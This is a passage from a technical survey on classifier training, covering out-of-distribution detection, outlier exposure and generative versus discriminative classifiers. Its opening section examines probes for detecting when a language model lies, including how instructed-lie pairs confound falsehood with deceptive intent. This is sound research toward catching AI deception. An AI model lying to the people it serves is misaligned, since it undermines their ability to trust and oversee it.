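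Pairs of honest and dishonest answers raise a similar problem. A researcher might ask the model factual questions it can answer, telling it to answer honestly in one half of each pair and to lie in the other. If the model follows the instructions, its honest answers will be true and its lies false, so the training data will contain only two of the four combinations of honesty and truth.

| | Answer is true | Answer is false |
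|---|---|---|
| **Meant honestly** | In the training pairs | Missing (an honest mistake) |
| **Meant as a lie** | Missing (a lie that happens to be true) | In the training pairs |

A probe could separate these pairs perfectly by detecting falsehood, the intention to deceive, or the instruction to lie. Testing it on more questions of the same kind would not show which one it detects. Testing it on honest mistakes would distinguish falsehood from the other two, and testing it on unprompted lies would show whether it depends on the instruction.

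Some methods try to find truth without any labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2023, turns each yes-or-no question $q$ into a pair, $q^+$ with the answer "yes" and $q^-$ with the answer "no". Only one of the two answers can be correct, so the probe's probabilities for them should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to zero. The loss for each question is

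$$\bigl(p(q^+) - (1 - p(q^-))\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(q^+),\, p(q^-)\bigr)^2.$$

A probe that detects the correct answer has a loss of zero, but so do many other probes. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal, let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe with $p(q^+) = h(q)$ and $p(q^-) = 1 - h(q)$ makes both terms of the loss zero for every question. In the animal example, this probe answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the others.

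In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features satisfy the method's consistency requirement in this way. The loss therefore can't determine which feature the probe finds. That depends on which features the activations express in a form the probe can use. In their experiments, several label-free methods produced classifiers that predicted some other prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge. Similarly, a classifier that could use either the muzzle or the snow can learn to use the snow.

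Labels reduce this freedom, because a probe that responds to animals will get many of the labeled questions wrong. But labels can't separate truth from a property that agrees with it in every training pair. Farquhar and colleagues expect future label-free methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating, and labels would not always remove that difficulty. If every statement in the training pairs comes from a well-informed speaker, "true" and "what this speaker believes" have the same labels. To separate them, the researcher would have to add speakers who are wrong, such as a narrator who believes that the Earth is flat, and label their statements by whether they are true.

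## Inputs that belong to none of the training classes

Even carefully matched pairs of photographs only show a network how its training classes differ from one another. If the dog-and-car network receives a photograph of a teapot, its softmax still has to divide a probability of one between "dog" and "car". The best it can do is give each class 0.5, and its loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

### Categories without an outer edge

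Training places a boundary between dogs and cars because the collection has photographs on both sides. It has no photographs on the far side of the dogs from the cars, so the dog category has no boundary there. In the earlier numerical example, a straight line divides the plane formed by the two features, and the classifier labels everything on one side "dog", including the wolf. An input with an animal score of 100 also falls on that side, although dogs average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier gives this input a higher probability of being a dog than it gives a typical dog.

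Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many neural networks share this flaw. Their result covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits of such a network follow straight lines joined at bends.

Take a network with a single input $x$ and two ReLU units. Suppose the cars in its training set lie between 0 and 1 and the dogs between 2 and 3. After training, the dog logit minus the car logit might be

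$$g(x) = 4\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 3) - 6.$$

The probability of "dog" is 0.88 at $x = 2$ and 0.998 at $x = 3$, where the training data end. Beyond that point the second unit halves the slope, but the line keeps rising. The probability is 0.99995 at $x = 5$ and about two billionths below 1 at $x = 10$. More units would add only a finite number of bends, and the line would continue forever after the last one.

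The exception is a last piece with no slope. When $x$ is negative, both units are off, so the gap stays at −6 and the network's confidence in "car" stays at 99.8%.

When the input $x$ has many components, the logits in each region have the form $Vx + a$, where $V$ has one row of slopes per class. Hein and colleagues assumed that no region gives two classes identical rows, a condition they consider very weak. They proved that, under this condition, for almost any $x$ the probability of some class approaches 1 as we multiply $x$ by larger and larger numbers.

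Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this problem. In these networks, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade to zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so no photograph can lie arbitrarily far from the training set, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It also can't explain the error on the wolf, which is close to the dogs.

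### Scores for unknown inputs

Engineers can score how unfamiliar each input looks and reject those that score too high. In open-set recognition, the classifier has to name an image's class if that class was in the training set and reject the image otherwise. Out-of-distribution detection covers any departure from the training data, including changes in low-level features such as noise, and doesn't require the system to classify the inputs it accepts. The two fields share many methods and test images.

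The simplest score is the highest probability that the softmax gives to any class. Another is the energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energy score is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so a lower energy means a more familiar input. With $K$ classes, it differs from minus the highest logit by at most $\log K$. The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example with three classes.

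| Photograph | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Car logit | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 8 | 1 | −9 | 0.999 | −8.00 |
| Dog that looks like a wolf | 6 | 5 | −11 | 0.731 | −6.31 |
| Teapot | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.909 | −2.09 |

A detector based on probability would reject the second dog before the teapot, because that dog's logits for dog and wolf are close together. A detector based on the energy score would reject the teapot before either dog.

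The level of the logits is informative even though adding 100 to all of them wouldn't change the loss. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, point out that networks usually start with small weights and that training penalises large ones. The slopes of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so training leaves the sum of the class weights close to zero. The logits of each photograph in the table therefore also add up to zero, and the highest logit measures the best class's lead over the average class.

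Neither score would flag the input at $x = 10$ in the one-dimensional example. If the logits sum to zero, its dog logit would be 10, compared with 3 for the most confidently classified dog in training, so the energy score would rank it as more familiar than any real dog.

### Accuracy on known classes

Researchers usually judge a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unknown input as less familiar than a random known one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50%.

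Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers with higher accuracy on their known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. They trained networks on some of the classes in several standard datasets and used the remaining classes as unknowns. Across three training methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones.

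In one test, a network learned 20 classes from a small version of ImageNet, and 180 other classes served as unknowns. Longer training, more varied image alterations and other standard improvements raised accuracy on the 20 classes from 64.3% to 84.2%. AUROC for detecting the unknowns rose from 68.9% to 83.0%, including a small gain from scoring by the highest logit instead of the highest probability. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of only 57.7% when scoring by the highest probability, using networks trained for 30 passes through the data. Some of the apparent advantage of more elaborate detectors therefore came from comparing them with poorly trained classifiers.

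The link was weaker across different network designs trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes close to the known ones in the WordNet hierarchy and 0.63 for distant ones. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

Accuracy is probably not the whole cause. In the test with 20 classes, the step that added label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence, raised accuracy by 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.6. Vaze and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers also have more trustworthy probabilities, but the supporting theory covers only inputs from the training distribution. Their other explanation is based on the length of the representation (the square root of the sum of its squared activations). Training lengthens the representations of images from known classes but keeps them shorter for images the network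 is uncertain about, and images from unknown classes tend to resemble the uncertain ones.

The unknown classes' similarity to the known ones affected AUROC much more than their number did. For a classifier of bird species, AUROC was 88.3% when the unknown species shared few visible attributes with the known ones, and 79.3% when they shared many. In the ImageNet test, using ten times as many unknown classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

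### The familiarity hypothesis

When a classifier's highest logit is low, the image may contain something new, or it may only lack the features of the known classes. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that logit-based novelty detectors work mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features.

A teapot probably gets low logits from the dog-and-car network because it has no fur, ears or wheels, and its spout makes almost no difference. Suppose one unit in the network's representation responds only to spouts. It outputs zero for every training photograph, so the loss never changes its last-layer weights, and the penalty on large weights shrinks them from their initial values. Such a unit also wouldn't reduce the loss, so the earlier layers aren't trained to create one.

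Dietterich and Guyer counted the active units in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. About 10 units had an activation above 1 for an image from one of those six classes, compared with about 6 for an image from the other four.

They then tested whether the missing activity concerned the object or its surroundings. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs and trains, and blurred the object in each photograph while leaving the background sharp. Units whose activity fell were responding to the object. For the photograph from an unknown class that looked least familiar, units that normally respond to an object and support the chosen class lowered that class's logit by 6.2. Units that became more active with blurring and count against the class lowered it by 1.1, and the remaining object-sensitive units lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all 857 photographs from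 unknown classes, the object-sensitive units that support the chosen class accounted for nearly all of the variation in the top logit.

This supports the hypothesis as an explanation of the score. The representation could still contain information about new objects, because a unit that never responds to known objects would have looked neutral in the blurring test.

The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object should make a detector treat it as new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but left the unknown ones sharp, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. They also tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary. On CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of only 59.7%, against 88.3% for the highest logit, even though it can in principle respond to unusual features that the last layer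 ignores. The highest probability reached 87.8%, so switching from probabilities to logits gained little there.

Familiarity fails as a signal when a photograph shows a new object beside a familiar one, because the familiar object raises the top logit. Unknown classes that closely resemble known ones cause similar errors, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. A wolf has most of the features that distinguish dogs from cars, so the dog-and-car network will probably score it as familiar.

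Some detectors look for new features directly. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) starts from a network pretrained on a large collection, whose early layers respond to many kinds of feature. It measures how much of an image's activity in an earlier layer the final representation doesn't explain. This approach depends on pretraining to supply features that the known classes didn't require.

### Adding the missing contrast

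If training on dogs and cars doesn't teach a network about teapots, an engineer can add other objects to the training set. Dietterich and Guyer tried this with ten known classes from CIFAR-100 and ten unknown ones. Adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, although the researchers still computed the score from only the ten known logits. The network also trained on nine times as many images, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the contrasts.

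Engineers can also use outliers, images from outside the known classes, without naming what each one shows. One option is to put them all into a background class. This adds the term $e^{z_{\text{background}} - z_{\text{dog}}}$ to the loss on a dog photograph, just as a wolf class would add one.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, argue that a background class wrongly requires very different objects to share one region of the representation. They keep only the $K$ known classes and train the network to give them equal probabilities on every outlier, using the loss

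$$\ell = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p(k \mid x) - 1/K$, so training lowers any logit whose class has a probability above $1/K$. If the dog-and-car network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for a teapot, the loss is 2.31, and it falls to 0.69 when both classes get 0.5. But the network would also give each class 0.5 for something halfway between a dog and a car. A second version of the loss, called Objectosphere, therefore also shortens the representations of outliers and lengthens those of known images.

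### How far the benefit reaches

Dhamija and colleagues tested these losses on kinds of unknown images that were not among the training outliers. The table shows the share of known images that the network accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unknown images.

| Known classes | Outliers in training | Unknown images in the test | No outliers | Background class | Equal probabilities | Objectosphere |
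|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of the CIFAR-100 groups | The other CIFAR-100 groups | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of the CIFAR-100 groups | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

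Training on letters as outliers protected the digit classifier against another script. It also helped with photographs, though the classifier already rejected most of those without it. Training on CIFAR photographs as outliers gave no protection against letters. A classifier can separate a digit from a photograph of a frog without learning what distinguishes a 5 from an S. Dhamija and colleagues connect this result to the value of hard negatives.

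However, training on outliers that resemble the known classes doesn't always help a classifier reject more distant inputs. When the known classes came from CIFAR-10, training on photographs of other objects improved the rejection of similar photographs but made little difference for house numbers. The equal-probabilities loss made the house-number result slightly worse.

More varied outliers seem to help with a wider range of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a similar equal-probabilities term to the loss and used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection from the web, as outliers for CIFAR. They tested on collections they had not used in training.

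| Known classes | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| 365 types of scene | 66.5% | 90.6% |

For the ImageNet classes and the scenes, the outliers came from a larger version of ImageNet. The researchers removed images that overlapped with specific collections, but sets this broad probably still contain many of the kinds of things shown in the test images. The table is therefore better evidence that the benefit carries over to new collections of images than that it carries over to entirely new kinds of object.

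When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier with noisy versions of images as outliers, it memorised the noise pattern and detected other unknown images no better than before. Hein and colleagues had more success by searching around each noise image for a variation that made the network more confident, then training the network on it. This lowered the network's confidence on noise and on some unrelated photo collections.

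### Detection with large pretrained models

Recent studies often use OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates near unknowns from far ones. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) describes near unknowns as closer to the known classes in meaning or appearance.

Large pretrained models have not closed the gap between the two. CLIP can compare an image with the names of both known classes and things outside them, so an engineer can supply the missing contrast in words. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these AUROC values for such a detector.

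| Known classes | Near unknowns | AUROC | Far unknowns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.8% | Handwritten digits | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | Handwritten digits | 99.97% |
| ImageNet | NINCO, a hand-picked set of difficult images | 84.2% | Textures | 96.7% |

In the last row, near unknowns will have lower scores partly by definition. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OpenOOD divides the unknowns for ImageNet by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by similarity of meaning. The CIFAR rows don't have this problem, but their classes overlap. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 includes trucks, so a detector that accepts a pickup as a truck is wrong only because the benchmark counts pickups as a new class.

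Someone also has to choose the outside names, and *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses other models to do this. For far unknowns, GPT-4 produces the initial categories, LLaVA (a model that handles both images and text) proposes outside classes, and the method picks the candidate least like the original category. Picking the least similar candidate suits inputs far from the training classes, such as textures and teapots, better than it suits closer ones, such as wolves.

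*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that large enough representations can detect unknown inputs without labels or further training, and its tests include near unknowns. But, as in class-incremental learning, pretraining has probably covered many of the classes that a benchmark treats as new. Vaze and colleagues had this problem with a transformer that departed from their trend and had been pretrained on classes they used as unknowns.

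Some systems that combine several signals still use familiarity scores. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) detects new species and activities in images by averaging the highest logit for each animal in an image and adding an estimate of how common such images are. If only one of several animals belongs to a new species, the average may stay high.

Researchers have developed and tuned most detectors on everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) compared detectors on several benchmarks and searched for new settings on each one, using examples of unknown images where the benchmark supplied them. So a detector that needs no outliers in training may still need a sample of them to work well on a new kind of image.

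## Classifiers that model each class separately

In most of the experiments so far, what a network learned about dogs depended partly on what it had to distinguish them from. This might be true of any program that learns from examples, or it might come from discriminative training, which only rewards a network for choosing the right label. Generative classifiers can help show which explanation is right, because they learn what members of each class look like.

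### Scoring an input under each class

During training, a generative classifier learns a model of the inputs in each class, $p(x \mid y)$. Common kinds of dog photograph get a high value under "dog", and unusual ones get a low value. To classify a new photograph, the classifier computes this value under every class and combines the results using Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}.$$

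The training loss on a photograph $x$ with label $y$ is $-\log p(x \mid y)$, which doesn't mention the other classes. Bayes' rule shows how it differs from the usual classification loss:

$$-\log p(x \mid y) = -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(x) + \log p(y).$$

The first term on the right is the classification loss, and the second is the loss for modelling photographs regardless of their class. The third depends only on how common the class is. Learning about fur hardly helps the model tell dogs from wolves, so it lowers the first term very little, but it does lower the second.

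Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a simple generative classifier. In the earlier numerical example, it models dogs as a Gaussian centered at $(4, 1)$, and adding wolves doesn't move that center. But when cars are the only other class, LDA still labels a typical wolf "dog", because it uses Bayes' rule to compare only the classes in the training set.

Unlike a discriminative classifier, a generative classifier also measures how unusual an input is for its class. Under the dog model, an input with an animal score of 100 is about $e^{4608}$ times less likely than an average dog. Bayes' rule still labels it "dog", but an engineer could reject it for its low likelihood. But Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier isn't guaranteed to detect inputs altered to fool it.

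### Diffusion models and language models as classifiers

Modelling photographs is much harder than modelling points on a plane. Recent work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to generate an image. In training, the program mixes noise $\epsilon$ into a photograph $x$, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture $x_t$ and the class $y$.

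Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such a model into a classifier without further training. They added noise to the photograph they wanted to classify, had the network predict the noise once for every class, and chose the class with the lowest average error. The method uses the approximation

$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) \rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

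where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $t$ sets the amount of noise, and the constant is the same for every class.

If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule becomes a softmax in which each class's logit is minus its error. If the errors for a photograph are 400 under "dog" and 405 under "car", the probability of "dog" is 0.993. If the engineer adds a wolf class with an error of 398, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.12, even though its own error stays at 400.

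Only the differences between the classes' errors affect the classification, and Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used this to make the method more accurate. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error varied widely with the random noise, but the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" varied much less. They therefore tested every class with the same noise.

A language model can classify text in a similar way. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, put a class token at the start of each training text and trained the model to predict each word from that token and the words before it. To classify a new text, they tried each class token and added up the log probabilities of the words. If "dull" is ten times as probable after the negative-review token as after the positive-review token, and the other words are equally probable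 after both, the review has a 10/11 probability of being negative.

They also trained diffusion classifiers for images. Their formula for the diffusion score lacks a minus sign, which seems to be a misprint because their procedure chooses the class with the lowest error.

### Results on five datasets

Li, Kumar and Pathak compared generative classifiers with standard discriminative ones on five datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon (tissue images from several hospitals), FMoW (satellite images) and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not). The "best alternative" is the most successful of three methods for reducing shortcuts. None of the methods used labels for the spurious feature.

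| Dataset | Harder test | Standard | Best alternative | Generative | Ordinary test, standard | Ordinary test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon | New hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | Worst region, another period | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
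| CivilComments | Worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative classifier had the highest score on every harder test. Its gain on Waterbirds was very large, but on CelebA it beat the best alternative by only half a point, which is too little to mean much. On CivilComments, it scored 8 points higher than the standard classifier on the worst group but almost 11 points lower on the ordinary test.

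The researchers trained all the classifiers from scratch so that differences in pretraining data would not affect the comparison, but this also lowers the baselines. The pretrained Waterbirds networks of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.9% accuracy on the worst group, or 92.9% with a new last layer. So 79.4% is not the best result on Waterbirds, though it is impressive for a model trained on so few images of birds.

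The generative image classifiers also relied partly on pretraining, because the network that compressed their input images had already trained on other photographs. When the researchers replaced it with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still nearly twice the standard classifier's score. On Camelyon, the simpler compression raised accuracy at the new hospital to 93.8%.

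In a preliminary test on CelebA, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet did better than one trained from scratch, but most of the gap to the generative classifier remained.

### Tests of the explanation

Li, Kumar and Pathak think that a discriminative network stops learning from typical examples once a shortcut classifies them confidently, as in gradient starvation. A generative model keeps learning from them because it still has to predict the rest of the input. To check this, they measured the size of the gradient on CivilComments. The discriminative model's gradient on typical examples soon fell almost to zero. The generative model's gradient was about the same for typical and exceptional examples and rose slightly during training.

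This fits the explanation, but a large gradient may come from details unrelated to the label. Most words in a comment are about equally likely whether or not the comment is toxic, and the generative model keeps learning to predict those too.

Another possibility is that learning to predict text gives any model better features. Moving the class token to the end of the comment tests this, because the model then learns to predict the words without knowing the class, and to predict the class from all the words. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same network trained only to predict the class and 61.4% for the model with the token at the start.

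With the label token at the end, the loss is $-\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$, which equals the generative loss apart from the fixed term $\log p(y)$. Models that learned the exact probabilities would therefore give the same answers wherever the token was. So the difference in results must depend on what each arrangement makes easy to learn from limited data, not just on whether the loss covers the whole input.

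Size doesn't seem to explain the results. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest standard image network had 26 million, but larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon. On CivilComments, the generative model was the smaller of the two. Architecture is harder to rule out. The standard classifier in the table processes the whole comment at once and reached 53.3% on the worst group, while the discriminative model that processes text from left to right reached 35.7%. That gap between two discriminative models is larger than the generative classifier's lead in the table.

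### When each kind of classifier wins

Li, Kumar and Pathak compared LDA with logistic regression, a discriminative linear classifier, on artificial data to find out what kind of data favours each approach. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. The core feature is normally distributed around $y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The spurious feature equals $yB$ in 90% of examples and $-yB$ in the rest, and about a thousand other features contain only noise.

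With unlimited data, the LDA formula gives the logit gap

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,x_{\text{core}} + \frac{1.6}{0.36\,B}\,x_{\text{spurious}}.$$

The spurious feature is always $B$ or $-B$, and it contributes 4.4 or −4.4 to the LDA score however large $B$ is. LDA weights a feature by the distance between its class means relative to its variance, so making the spurious feature stronger without making it more reliable doesn't change its contribution. But logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin boundary on these data, and a larger $B$ achieves the required margin with smaller weights.

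If $\sigma$ is 0.15, the core feature contributes about 89 to the gap for a typical example, far more than the spurious feature. If $\sigma$ is 0.6, it contributes only 5.6, and LDA gets only 63% of the exceptions right. LDA does this poorly partly because it assumes the spurious feature follows a bell curve, although the feature takes only two values. A classifier that used the true probabilities would give the spurious feature a weight of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, in the gap and get 84% of the exceptions right.

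The simulations, which used limited data, showed a similar pattern. With $\sigma$ at 0.15 and moderate noise, the two classifiers were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but only logistic regression did much worse on the exceptions. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. With $\sigma$ at 0.6, LDA was less accurate than logistic regression on both ordinary and exceptional examples.

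The researchers then varied the noise and the size of $B$, using 32 training examples. Logistic regression did better on both tests when there was little noise. LDA did better on both when there was a lot, because logistic regression used the noise to memorise examples. In between, logistic regression often did better on ordinary data and LDA on the exceptions. The researchers match CelebA and CivilComments to this middle case and Waterbirds to the noisy one. They inferred this from the results without measuring the noise or the reliability of the features, so an engineer can't yet use the analysis to choose a method for a new dataset.

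### Replication and criticism

Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, repeated part of the comparison using transformers for both kinds of classifier, again trained from scratch. They also tested a generative model that divides an image into 256 pieces and predicts them one at a time, in 20 random orders. The classifier averages the scores from these orders. The table shows results for the smaller of two model sizes.

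| Harder test | Standard | Diffusion | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 34.2% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| FMoW, worst region, another period | 13.7% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Camelyon, new hospital | 58.1% | 58.6% | 78.3% |

The advantage held on CelebA and FMoW with more closely matched architectures. On Camelyon, the diffusion classifier was no better than the standard one, and slightly worse at the larger size. The model with random orders did much better, so the benefit depends on how a generative model breaks up the image as well as on its being generative.

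The main criticism comes from *Generative vs Discriminative?* by Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), who found the opposite result. They object that the Gaussian comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the fitting method, because LDA calculates its solution directly while logistic regression approaches its solution step by step. They instead used gradient descent to train two small networks on similar artificial data, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440. The generative network did worse on the worst group, and adding noise features reduced its accuracy almost to chance.

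But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. The generative network models each feature as a single bell curve, given the features before it. In their data, the spurious feature within each class is a mixture of two bell curves, so the network can't represent it exactly. A more flexible model of the inputs might do better.

Kasa and colleagues also tested language models on film reviews, rewriting most positive reviews in modern slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. When style matched the verdict 90% of the time, a generative classifier built on GPT-2 and a classifier built on BERT were both right about 90% of the time overall. But on the combination of style and verdict that each handled worst, the GPT-2 classifier got almost none right, while BERT got about 27%. The researchers caution that GPT-2 and BERT differ in design and pretraining, so this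 comparison can't show that generative training caused the difference.

On CivilComments, the two papers even disagree about where to put the class token. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with overall accuracy in parentheses, for models trained from scratch. The figures from Kasa and colleagues are for their largest models.

| Model | Li, Kumar and Pathak | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
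| Class token first (generative) | 61.4% (79.8%) | 36.7% (90.0%) |
| Class token last | 35.4% (91.7%) | 54.0% (92.1%) |
| Standard classifier | 53.3% (90.6%) | 42.2% (91.9%) |

One reason for the disagreement may be how readily each model labels a comment toxic. Most comments aren't toxic, and the smallest generative model that Kasa and colleagues trained had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Its scores match those of a model that labels every comment "not toxic". Li, Kumar and Pathak chose their models by accuracy averaged equally over the two labels, while Kasa and colleagues used a measure that gives more weight to the common label. A model that labels more comments toxic will do better on groups of toxic comments and worse overall, without using better features. Comparing the models at the same false-alarm rate would show how much of the disagreement remains.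 Kasa and colleagues also used only one random seed for the text models.

### What still depends on the other data

A generative model can learn a shortcut too. In Waterbirds, a perfect model of each class would include how often its birds appear on land, so Bayes' rule would give the background the same influence as in a perfect discriminative classifier. Any advantage of generative classifiers must therefore come from how imperfect models learn from limited data. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how this could happen, in which training a network to remove noise encourages it to learn more balanced features, while training it to classify favours the easy ones.

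Classifiers based on large pretrained diffusion models show both desirable and undesirable biases. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, report that a classifier based on the image generator Imagen had a 99% preference for shape over texture. But Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found that a classifier based on Stable Diffusion lost far more accuracy than a version of CLIP when they altered the background. The diffusion score adds up errors over the whole image, so a background that fills most of the image can outweigh the object.

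In the same study, the diffusion classifier was less likely to assign one object's colour to another. With pairs of fruit or vegetables in their natural colours, it chose the other object's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP. Both models had trained on large collections from the web, so these differences may not come only from the type of training.

The other classes can also affect how a generative classifier models dogs. The diffusion models here use one network for every class, with the class as an input, so training on wolves changes weights that are also used to score dogs. Even LDA estimates one covariance matrix from all the classes. Training a separate model for each class avoids this, but then no class can benefit from features learned on another. Khademi Nori and Kim proved a theorem in favour of generative classifiers, but in their class-incremental experiments,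 separate models were much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a discriminative network trained on all the classes together.

Comparing every class also takes time. For Waterbirds, Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 noise samples for each of the two classes, so classifying one photograph took 200 passes through the network instead of one. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds per image, even after dropping unlikely classes early. Sudakov and colleagues report that the model with random orders is up to 25 times faster than a diffusion classifier, but it still must score the image under each class.

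All these comparisons kept the list of classes fixed and changed the groups, the source of the images or the background. They therefore test how generative classifiers perform when combinations of features are missing, not when classes are missing. Researchers could test the effect of missing classes by running the proposed experiment with wolves and foxes on both kinds of classifier.
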